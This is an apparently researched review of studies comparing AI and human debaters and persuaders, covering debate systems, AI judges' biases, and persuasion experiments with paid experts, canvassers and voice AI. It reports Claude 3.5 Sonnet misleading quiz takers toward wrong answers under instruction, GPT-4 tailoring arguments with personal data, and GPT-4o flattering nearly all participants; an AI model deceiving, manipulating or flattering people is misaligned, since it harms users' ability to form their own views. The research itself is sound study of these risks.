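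IBM's tests on 78 motions are more informative. For each motion, raters read up to nine opening speeches without knowing their source, and 15 raters scored each speech from 1 to 5. Project Debater beat all the other automatic systems, including two that used GPT-2, an early LLM. Its scores were close to those of the human experts, but significantly lower.

A second test included rebuttals. Raters read two speeches by Project Debater with a human opponent's speech between them, and rated how strongly they agreed that the system had given a decent performance. The average was at least 4 out of 5 for 50 of the 78 motions. But "decent" is a low bar, and the test did not compare the system with an experienced debater. The human opponent was also replying to another person's opening speech, so nobody had attacked the system's own case.

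The researchers found that some of the system's failures were basic errors, in which its arguments were on the right topic but missed the point of disagreement between the two sides. For a motion on increasing the use of artificial insemination, it produced arguments about livestock. For a motion against subsidising athletes, it gave several arguments about injuries and ill health and only partly addressed whether subsidies were a good idea.

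The paper concluded that "humans still prevail" at debate, which was a fair reading of the evidence in 2021. However, its assumption that a debating system would need many specialised parts no longer holds, because a single LLM can now write an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing statement.

### An LLM against 20 experienced debaters

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The debates had an Oxford-style format with six turns. Five independent raters read an anonymised version of each debate, named a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality.

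The LLM won 51.2 percent of the time, which would be 256 of 500 verdicts if every rater gave one. Chance could easily have moved this figure by four points in either direction, and probably by more, because five verdicts on the same debate are not independent. The result is therefore consistent with the LLM being slightly better or slightly worse than its opponents, but hard to reconcile with a large advantage for either side.

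The LLM also ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score, behind five humans and ahead of 15. This rank looks better than its record of winning half its debates, but a debater can score highly for clarity and confidence and still lose to someone with a better argument. The human averages are also less reliable than the LLM's because each person took part in only about five debates, so luck with motions or raters may have placed some of them above or below the LLM.

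The LLM generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, coming across as clearer, more confident and more formal. They scored about the same on most measures of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality.

The LLM matched humans on most, but not all, dimensions of substance and presented its arguments better, yet it did not win clearly more than half of its debates. This suggests that presentation counted for little when raters picked a winner. Alternatively, the LLM may have been behind on a dimension of substance that mattered a lot to the raters, without its presentation making up for the gap.

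Scores for evidence are harder to interpret because raters who do not check sources can judge only how good the evidence looks, whether it comes from an LLM or a human.

Raters gave their opinion of the motion before and after reading, and it tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether that was the LLM or a human. The winners may have persuaded them, or raters who were changing their minds for other reasons may have given the win to the side they were starting to agree with. But there is no sign that raters admired the LLM's arguments as a performance without believing them.

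Written debates suit LLMs in some ways, because humans cannot benefit from a good voice or a well-timed pause. But Llama 3.1 was almost two years old when the paper appeared, and much stronger models had replaced it. The best LLMs of late 2026 could probably do better than a draw against experienced debaters in the same format. The result is weaker evidence about how LLMs would do against champions, since the humans in the experiment were experienced but not necessarily among the world's best.

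### DeepDebater and policy debate

Policy debate, a popular after-school activity in the United States, has far more elaborate rules than IBM's match did. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan, and the negative team argues against it. The teams give eight speeches in total and cross-examine each other. Most of their material is "cards", quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a one-line summary. Many debaters speak extremely fast so they can read out more cards.

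*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, an AI system built for policy debate. It assigns each part of a case to a small group of LLM agents, which are copies of a model with different roles. One agent proposes an argument and searches more than three million evidence cards that students have used in tournaments. Another reviews the draft and sends it back for changes until it approves the draft or the group reaches a set number of rounds.

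If the affirmative team proposes a national high-speed railway, its agents need cards showing that current transport causes harm, that nobody is about to fix it and that the railway would. The negative agents could then argue that the railway would raise the price of steel and slow down housebuilding, or that more buses would solve the problem for less money. They might also claim that the plan falls outside the motion, or attack the philosophy behind it. For each later speech, the system reads the transcript of the debate so far.

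Five coaches, each with more than ten years' experience, compared three arguments by DeepDebater with three written by people on the same topic, without knowing which were which. They gave DeepDebater 4.32 out of 5 for overall quality and the human arguments 3.65. DeepDebater also scored higher for factual accuracy (4.45 to 3.98) and for summarising its sources faithfully (4.81 to 4.05). The comparison was very small, even though the researchers ran it three times. The human arguments came from a large archive of high school and college debates, so they may not have been among the best that people can write.

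The researchers simulated 20 full debate rounds. In ten, DeepDebater argued against a human-written affirmative case. In the other ten, it presented its own affirmative case against a human-written negative speech. Google's Gemini model judged the transcripts, awarding DeepDebater nine wins as the negative and eight as the affirmative, or 85 percent overall.

DeepDebater can accept human opponents, but in these 20 rounds it faced only speeches that humans had written beforehand. No debater was there to spot a weak card, ask an awkward question in cross-examination, or drop a losing argument and concentrate on a better one.

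The word "superpersuasive" in the title is also too strong for the experiments to support, because they did not measure anyone's opinion. The 17 wins came from 20 debates, which is a small sample even if one accepts every verdict. A system with a true win rate of 65 percent could do that well with some luck.

The researchers checked whether the result depended on their choice of judge by giving the same 20 transcripts to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which put DeepDebater's win rate at 80 and 83 percent. (The second figure is odd, since a win rate over 20 debates should be a multiple of 5 percent.) The three judges agreed closely, but they could all share the same bias. DeepDebater also runs on a smaller version of GPT-4.1, so one of the judges was closely related to the model it was grading.

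### Why AI verdicts need care

A Chinese-language experiment shows how far AI and human judges can diverge. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested Agent4Debate, a system in which four LLM agents research, plan, write and review speeches. The ten human debaters had two to four years of training and two days to prepare for each motion. They spoke aloud, software transcribed their speeches, and they read the AI's replies on a screen. An AI judge and three experienced human debating judges, who had no part in developing the system, assessed each debate.

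In 30 debates between the system and humans, the human judges gave the system an average of 1.78 out of 3 points (59 percent) and its opponents 1.22. The AI judge gave the system 2.58 points (86 percent) and its opponents 0.42. With only 30 debates, the human judges' scores could easily reflect an even contest, but the AI judge's scores look like a lopsided win for the system.

Rankings of all the human and AI debaters, which also used debates between AI systems, show the same gap. In the human judges' rankings, the human debaters placed below Agent4Debate when it used any of the three best LLMs, but above the four other versions. The AI judge ranked the human debaters below all seven versions.

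Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons. The AI judge scored language and sources separately, and speech recognition had left the human speeches full of errors and verbal tics. People also rarely cite sources properly when speaking. The human judges cared more about logic and debating skill, and seem to have made allowances for bad transcripts. The AI judge agreed with them less often when a human took part than when two AI systems debated.

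*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of AI judges. The researchers asked 23 LLMs to score 631 opening speeches from IBM's tests of Project Debater, using the same scale as the 15 people who had scored each speech. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from Project Debater and six other automatic or partly automatic methods.

Several AI judges agreed with individual people about as closely as people agreed with each other, and larger models generally ranked the speeches in an order closer to the human average. But OpenAI's o3, one of the most advanced models in the experiment, did worse than some much weaker ones.

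The AI judges also exaggerated the differences between good and bad speeches. Qwen-72B, for example, gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4 out of 5, much as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The paper suggests that this is partly because averaging 15 human scores smooths out extreme opinions. Averaging would explain why the human scores for any one speech are moderate, but not why the AI's average for a whole group of speeches is so much lower.

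This exaggeration can make a small advantage look overwhelming. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would prefer one side's argument for lowering the speed limit. An AI judge that reliably notices the same small difference might choose that side 90 times out of 100. Both would be right about which argument is better, but the AI's 90 percent would greatly overstate the share of people it would convince. DeepDebater's 85 percent could overstate its advantage with people in the same way. In the Chinese experiment, an AI judge gave an almost identical score, while humans gave 59 percent.

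The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches and compared them with the human experts' speeches. All five AI judges preferred the GPT-4.1 speeches. AI judges had been harsher than people on earlier machine-written speeches, so they evidently do not favour a speech just because a machine wrote it.

But no human scored the new speeches. The LLM judges had performed well on human speeches and on the clumsy output of older systems, but nobody checked whether they would also perform well on fluent modern prose. The GPT-4.1 speeches had neat paragraphs, three clear arguments and a summary, while the human ones were transcripts of people talking. As Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge, LLM judges tend to be biased towards style, and one of the five belonged to the GPT-4.1 family. Opening speeches also don't test whether a debater can answer an opponent.

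The wording of the question can change an AI's verdict. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged debates about as well as human evaluators did. But GPT-3.5 did worse than random guessing when asked to name the loser instead of the winner. GPT-4 was much less sensitive to that change, though it did worse when the two sides were labelled "Pro" and "Con". Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but it would still be sensible to ask an AI judge the same question in several ways before trusting its answer.

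### Live spoken contests

Spoken contests between humans and LLMs have attracted attention but produced very little evidence about who is better. In January 2026, the Indian broadcaster Republic put its editor-in-chief, Arnab Goswami, against a voice AI from the company Blue Machines on live television. Republic World's *Arnab vs AI* promised an unscripted exchange with no moderator. The broadcaster's accounts mention no judges or audience vote.

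In Republic World's *Arnab Vs AI* (2026), Goswami accused the AI of inconsistency because it had called Osama bin Laden a bad man but described Afzal Guru and Yasin Malik, whom Goswami considers terrorists, as controversial figures. The AI replied that it was designed to follow the framing of a question, and that its answers aimed to avoid offence and comply with different legal systems. A good debater would have defended the distinction or withdrawn it. When Goswami pressed further, the AI told him not to trust it as a moral agent.

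Of all these contests, this one came closest to a critic challenging an AI's own values, and by the broadcaster's account the AI handled it badly. This does not show that AI systems in general cannot defend their values, because this one was a commercial product for businesses, and its developers had good reasons to make it avoid taking sides. A system trained to win debates would probably have resisted the challenge more strongly.

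Mixed teams of humans and AI have also debated in public. In November 2019, Project Debater assisted two human teams at the Cambridge Union in a debate on whether AI would do more harm than good (Fortune, 2019). On 18 October 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences provided the debaters for a more ambitious version in Huairou, on the outskirts of Beijing. Two of its doctoral students and two AI agents on each side debated whether people still need to learn programming in the age of AI.

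According to Beijing Daily's *AI辩手嘴皮子有多厉害* (2026), both sides had the same mix of humans and AI agents, who took turns speaking and rebutting each other from the opening statements through to a free debate. A team at the academy's Institute of Computing Technology developed the agents and their platform. The report does not name any judges or a winner. With mixed teams, a verdict would have revealed little about whether the humans or the AI debated better. To compare them, adjudicators would have had to score each speaker separately.

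As of October 2026, no AI has been documented beating champion debaters in a full-length spoken debate before independent adjudicators. Earlier that year, AI outdid world champions at persuading survey participants, but in separate text conversations. Agent4Debate debated humans who spoke aloud before experienced judges, but its opponents were not champions and its own speeches were text on a screen.

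This gap in the record is not good evidence that an AI would lose, because hardly anyone seems to have tried, and tournaments that forbid the internet during preparation are unlikely to invite an LLM. A convincing test would use many motions, have each side argue both for and against, and give human and AI speeches the same synthetic voice so that adjudicators could not easily tell them apart. Showing that the AI was better than its opponents would usually take about 20 debates if its true win rate were 80 percent, and about 200 if it were 60 percent.

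## Experiments that compare AI and human persuaders

Researchers have compared AI and human persuaders in thousands of short written conversations, so there is far more evidence about persuasion than about full-length debates. In most of these experiments, the AI and the human persuaders talk to members of the public, not to each other. The human persuaders in early experiments were mostly ordinary people with little reason to try hard. More recently, AI has also been more persuasive than debating champions competing for cash prizes.

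### Short debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing AI in a debate, because the people whose opinions were measured also argued back. The researchers recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then gave them a random side to argue and an opponent for the other side, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. The two wrote opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions, with three or four minutes for each, and the participant rated the proposition again.

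In half the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 had instructions to use these facts to make its arguments more persuasive. Human opponents saw the same facts but had only a few minutes to decide how to use them.

GPT-4 did best when it had this information. Participants who debated an informed GPT-4 had 81 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated an uninformed human (95 percent confidence interval, 26 to 161 percent). The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 40 percent of people would end up above some point on the agreement scale after debating a human, 81 percent higher odds would raise that to about 55 percent.

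When GPT-4 lacked the personal information, its advantage over humans was only 22 percent, with an interval of −16 to 77 percent, so it may have had no advantage. Humans with the information did slightly worse than humans without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper also expresses its main result as a percentage. When the informed GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. This is not the share of opponents whose minds GPT-4 changed or the share of debates it won. For example, suppose 100 people debate the informed GPT-4, 100 similar people debate a human, and someone compares them in pairs. If the two opponents were equally persuasive in 40 pairs, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39 of the other 60 and the human in about 21. The figure comes from the odds, since 1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) is about 0.64. In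 a simpler analysis, the average difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

In every condition except the one with the informed GPT-4, participants tended to finish more attached to the side they had been told to defend. Someone who has spent ten minutes defending school uniforms may be less open to the case against them than someone who has only listened. This is a reason to expect smaller effects when both sides argue than when the persuadee has no case to defend.

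The original paper claimed that the personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error in the comparison between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. The corrected estimate is that the information raised the odds by 49 percent, with an interval from −3 to 128 percent and a p-value of 0.07 instead of 0.04. The information may have helped, but this experiment does not establish that it did. In later experiments by Hackenburg and his colleagues, personalization added less than one percentage point, so a large benefit seems unlikely.

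GPT-4's lead was also less clear on topics that people felt strongly about. The researchers sorted the 30 propositions into three groups by the strength of opinion in an earlier survey. Their preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives keeping the penny in circulation as an example of a topic with weak opinions, and considering race in college admissions as one with strong opinions. On the strong-opinion topics, the informed GPT-4 raised the odds by 64 percent, but the interval ran from −15 to 216 percent. The estimate is imprecise because each group contained only a third of the debates. GPT-4 may well be less persuasive when opinions are strong, but a drop from 81 to 64 percent is much too small to show this with so few debates.

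The human opponents set a modest standard of comparison. They received about £2.50 whether or not they persuaded anyone, and many had to defend a side they disagreed with. This disagreement does not seem to explain the result, because GPT-4's lead remained when the researchers counted only human opponents who agreed with the side they defended. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than the humans did. About three quarters of the participants who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI, but it still persuaded some of them.

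### Paying people to persuade

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared paid human persuaders with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. Each participant chatted with either a human persuader or Claude, which tried to steer them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

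Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent with a paid human. When the promoted answer was correct, the figures were 88.6 and 85.1 percent, which leaves little room for a difference because many people would have chosen the correct answer anyway. When it was wrong, they were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. Claude was better than the humans at both helping and misleading people, though quiz takers still rejected the wrong answers more than half the time.

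Claude's influence faded over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues think quiz takers learned that Claude was unreliable. A persuader who has to give bad advice half the time will eventually lose credibility if listeners can find out that the advice was bad. Political opinions can rarely be checked so clearly, so people may take much longer to stop trusting a persuader on political subjects.

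Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined the results of earlier studies and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. But results varied between studies, and three features (the model, the design of the conversation and the subject) together accounted for about 82 percent of that variation. The researchers warn that they had few studies to work with. If the pattern holds, the average is a poor guide to the most persuasive systems, because it includes strong and weak systems, used well and badly.

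In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. An experiment that compares one paragraph by an LLM with one by a human therefore leaves much of the LLM's persuasive ability unmeasured.

### Debating champions and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human persuaders. They released their paper in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The current version has a more cautious title (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*), some different figures and a new follow-up survey. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees.

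Three of the experiments measured political opinions. Each persuadee first answered three questions about one of ten stances on British policy, for example that the UK should raise the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs have to work into their late sixties. The average of the three answers gave a score from 0 to 100. A website then randomly connected the persuadee to a human persuader, an AI persuader or, for comparison, an AI that chatted about something non-political. Nobody told the persuadee whether their partner was human. The two wrote to each other for up to ten turns, and then the persuadee answered the same three questions again.

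The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their instructions were to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

The researchers compared the AI persuaders with four groups of people. They recruited the first group, random lay people, through Prolific. For the second, selected lay people, they ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 4 of the 56 were world champions. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

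| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected lay people | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
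| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each lead has a confidence interval of about ±1.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain any of them. The four best persuaders in every group except the random lay people won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected lay people and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with AI's. The debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50 per conversation.

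The debaters also had the advantage of choosing the ten policy stances that everyone had to argue for. They voted for the ones they thought they could argue most persuasively.

The debaters had nearly twice the effect of random lay people, so skill clearly made a difference among the humans. But none of the groups was doing exactly what it had trained for. Debaters learn to beat an opponent in front of judges rather than to persuade one stranger by text message. Canvassers may depend on their voice, face and sense of when to stop talking. Both groups were probably still closer to expert text persuaders than anyone else the researchers could have hired, because hardly anyone persuades people by text for a living.

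The paper also reports a second analysis, in which AI's lead over the elite debaters is 6.0 points instead of 4.6. The 4.6 comes from comparing the debaters with AI's average effect across all three experiments on political opinions, which was about 12.9 points. The 6.0 comes from comparing them only with the AI persuaders in their own experiment, which did better than that average. The 6.0 is arguably the fairer figure because it compares persuaders who worked during the same period under the same conditions, though the 4.6 is based on more AI conversations. In both analyses, the debaters had roughly 60 percent of AI's effect.

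About one in twenty persuadees in the first experiment dropped out before giving their final opinion, and fewer of them had been talking to an AI than to a human. This could have biased the comparison. Human persuaders would look better than they were if the people they annoyed tended to leave, but they would look worse if people who were about to change their minds left. The researchers calculated how much the dropouts could have distorted the results, and AI was still more persuasive under the assumptions least favourable to it.

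### Coaching the debaters

Chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so the debaters might have caught up if they had seen how the AI argued. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues invited them back, and 43 returned. They spent two four-hour sessions using a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the persuadee, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

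The debaters then argued for the same stances again. Their messages were 19 percent longer, and they made 54 percent more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

The coaching may have done very little. The debaters' estimated improvement was 1 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. AI's lead over them fell by nearly 2 points, from 6.0 to 4.1, so coaching may not account for all of the narrowing. A course longer than eight hours might have helped more, since the debaters had built up their habits over an average of nine years of competition.

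Slowing the AI down was more effective. An AI that wrote messages of human length at human speed was about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Whether any individual beat AI

A group's average could hide a few people who were more persuasive than AI, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This produced 318 estimates, including two for each coached debater, one from before the coaching and one from after.

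The average elite debater held only about 18 conversations, so an individual's raw score depended heavily on luck, such as being paired with several open-minded people. The researchers corrected for this by moving each score towards the average for that person's group. After the correction, the best persuader was a coached debater whose effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in those two experiments.

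Without the correction, three of the 318 scores were far enough above AI's to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as AI, luck alone would have put about 16 scores that far ahead, so the three are no evidence that anyone was more persuasive than AI.

The paper also estimates that a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding AI. This estimate is less convincing because it assumes that persuasive ability follows a bell curve within each group. Bell curves fit best near the middle, but a once-in-a-generation persuader would be at the far end. The safer conclusion is that the skill needed to reach an international debating semi-final is not enough to beat AI at this task, though some people may be able to.

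AI led on all ten policy stances, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points for those at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 points for those at the 25th. The lead varied more with prior opinion. It was 8.7 points among persuadees who began relatively opposed to the stance and 3.7 points among those who began relatively favourable. Part of this difference is probably arithmetic, because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10.

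Trying to compete with AI on facts does not fully explain why the human persuaders lost. In 71 percent of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or attentive questions than on information. AI still led by 6.0 points over these persuaders, whose conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on information.

### Raising money for charity

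*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could change both people's attitudes and their behaviour, but that the two effects were uncorrelated. AI persuaders that focused on information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to act, for example by signing a petition. AI's success in changing opinions about pensions was therefore a poor predictor of whether it could raise money.

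In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave persuadees a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers worked for AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in the earlier research on political action.

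Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence. Claude persuaded slightly more people to give something than the canvassers did, and those who gave donated larger amounts. Claude's effect was about three times the canvassers', but this ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

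Persuadees also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. These ratings may partly reflect a good overall impression of Claude, since it scored higher on every quality the researchers asked about. Even so, they suggest that the canvassers did not make up for being weaker on facts by being warmer, at least in writing.

The experiment used real money, but only a small amount. The persuadees had just received the pound, could not spend it before deciding, and risked nothing by giving it away. Asking a stranger on a doorstep for £10 a month, as professional fundraisers do, is a different task. The result shows that AI's advantage can extend to a small, immediate action, but a large or repeated donation would be a much harder test.

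### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the persuadees again. In response, 2,782 people from the experiments on political opinions rated the stances they had discussed, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among these 2,782 people, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

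AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. Its effect had not worn off faster than the humans' effect, as it might have if people had been impressed only briefly, but about 85 percent of the effect had gone. In the donation experiment, persuadees received another £1 about four and a half months later. Those who had talked to Claude gave about as much as those who had talked to a canvasser, with no detectable difference.

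The researchers did not publish a plan for the follow-up in advance, and many of the original persuadees did not reply. The general pattern is still credible because it fits the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Opinions seem to drift back over the following months, probably because people forget the arguments or hear others.

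A single conversation of about 15 minutes still had an effect of 1.9 points ten months later, which is not trivial. A campaign that reached people just before an election would not need the effect to last that long, and one that could talk to the same people every week might be able to renew it. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, or whether people would become harder to persuade, as the quiz takers did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

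### Persuasion by voice

All of these comparisons used written text, where AI benefits from its speed and people cannot use their voices.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken persuasion with 616 people in Britain. Participants rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10, and most of them then talked to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. They could interrupt it as they could a person. The AI had to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough in one condition and that it had gone too far in another, and it had no assigned stance in a third. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

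In both conditions where the AI had an assigned stance, participants' opinions moved towards that stance, although nobody had instructed the AI to persuade them. The shift was larger when the AI argued that feminism had not gone far enough. Opinions also moved in that direction when the AI had no assigned stance, so it may have argued more effectively for the side it already leaned towards. The AI flattered or accommodated nearly all participants, but this was not associated with how much they changed their minds.

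The experiment shows that an AI can shift opinions in speech as well as in writing. But it had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether AI does this better than people. According to Frantzi and colleagues, there is still little evidence comparing voice-based AI with humans. A useful next experiment would have the elite debaters and an AI with a convincing voice each try to persuade strangers by telephone. If the AI's lead disappeared, that would suggest its lead in the written experiments came more from typing than from argument.

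### From experiments to the outside world

In the experiments, AI outperformed skilled people under conditions that rarely occur elsewhere. The researchers paid the persuadees to take part and tested only stances on British policy. People in other countries, or people arguing about their religion or their marriage, might respond differently.

The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that friends and doctors often persuade by message too, and that an existing relationship can make such messages unusually effective. The website also blocked copying and pasting to stop anyone from using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Outside the experiment, a debater with eight hours of research could have pasted in prepared answers, which would have reduced AI's speed advantage.

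Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that current AI probably does not out-persuade professionals in the world at large. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what a whole society takes for granted, so the experiments cover only a small part of it. A 14-minute chat with a stranger cannot test a politician's ability to hold a crowd or a diplomat's ability to earn a rival's trust over years. Linch also thinks that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

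In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the researcher Felix Simon similarly accepts that AI has become very good at persuasion but thinks it may be harder to turn this into real influence. He also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Researchers cannot tell which of the two has happened from a change in a score out of 100.

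These are good reasons not to predict election results from the experiments, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI is the better persuader once a conversation has started, because the human persuaders faced the same paid strangers on the same artificial website. The result was also repeated within the research programme, where AI beat debaters in two experiments and canvassers in two more. No other team appears to have repeated the comparison with elite debaters. An independent replication would be useful, preferably with different topics and in another country.

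Companies have released more capable models since the experiments ended in May 2026. These models may be more persuasive, although in the 2025 experiments a model's later training mattered more than its size.

The main limitation for the question of adversarial debate is that the AI and the experts never argued with each other. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues did arrange contests between an older LLM and experienced debaters, and the LLM won only about half the time. The two results do not conflict, because the models and judges were different. But they are consistent with AI being much better at persuading people who know little about a subject than at beating someone who can attack its case.

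The transcripts might show how well the AI answered objections, but the researchers have released only 24 examples, along with measurements taken from the rest. They withheld the other transcripts under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, because many contain personal data and because developers could use them to train more persuasive AI. Both reasons are sensible, but they leave outside experts unable to check in the thousands of other conversations whether the AI had a good answer to each objection or moved on to another point.

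## Whether AI wins by reasoning better or by saying more

AI might out-persuade debating champions because its arguments are better, or because it fits many more of them into a conversation. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that quantity explains most of its lead. But finding so many relevant points takes some skill. Other researchers have tested reasoning more directly, by examining whether LLMs can analyse a debate, resist a fallacy and concede when they should.

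### AI at human speed

An ordinary AI persuader in these experiments sent 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers added a constrained AI that had to roughly match the elite debaters' length and pace. Its targets were 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

Software set the timing by drawing a random delay near the target. Length was harder to control because the LLMs followed the instruction only loosely, and some consistently wrote too much. The researchers reset each LLM's target every day to make up for earlier errors. For example, if an LLM had averaged 61 words over the first half of the experiment, its new target would be 41, to bring the overall average to 51. The constrained AI ultimately averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

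Constraining the AI removed its lead over the coached debaters. The ordinary AI's persuasive effect was 4.2 points larger than the constrained AI's and 4.1 points larger than the debaters'. The match was not exact, since the debaters wrote slightly more (59 words) and took slightly longer (110 seconds) than the constrained AI.

The constrained AI still had about 70 percent of the ordinary AI's effect, and the debaters had needed years of competition, paid research and eight hours of coaching to match it. Volume therefore seems to explain why the ordinary AI was more persuasive than the experts, but not how the constrained AI could equal them with the same number of words.

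The experiment changed length and delay together, so it cannot show which mattered more. Length seems the better guess, because conversations had at most ten turns, which limits how much a persuader can say in short messages, however fast they type. Longer messages also take humans longer to write. At the debaters' original pace of 54 words in 95 seconds, a 294-word message would take more than eight minutes.

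Persuadees also rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Ratings for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points, and it seemed more human than the unconstrained AI. This fits the idea that the constraint mainly took away information.

### Counting the claims

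Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the important difference was claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation, whether true or false. "The state pension age rose last year" would count as a claim, but "pensioners deserve better" would not. An automated system extracted the claims and checked them by searching the web. The ordinary AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

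The researchers then compared claim density with persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. A line fitted to the 13 points had an R² of 0.89, which means that claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. An R² of 0 would mean that the line predicted no better than the average, and an R² of 1 would mean that every point lay on the line. The line used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 6 claims to 12 was associated with the same gain in persuasive effect as going from 12 to 24.

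The fit is remarkably close, but a correlation over 13 points does not prove that claims cause persuasion. The groups differed in other ways. Someone who knows a lot about pensions will probably make more claims and also choose better ones. Persuasiveness could also lead to more claims, because persuadees could end the conversation after the second turn, and a persuader who held their interest had more turns to make claims. Each point is also an average over at least 179 conversations, which hides how differently individuals reacted to the same number of claims.

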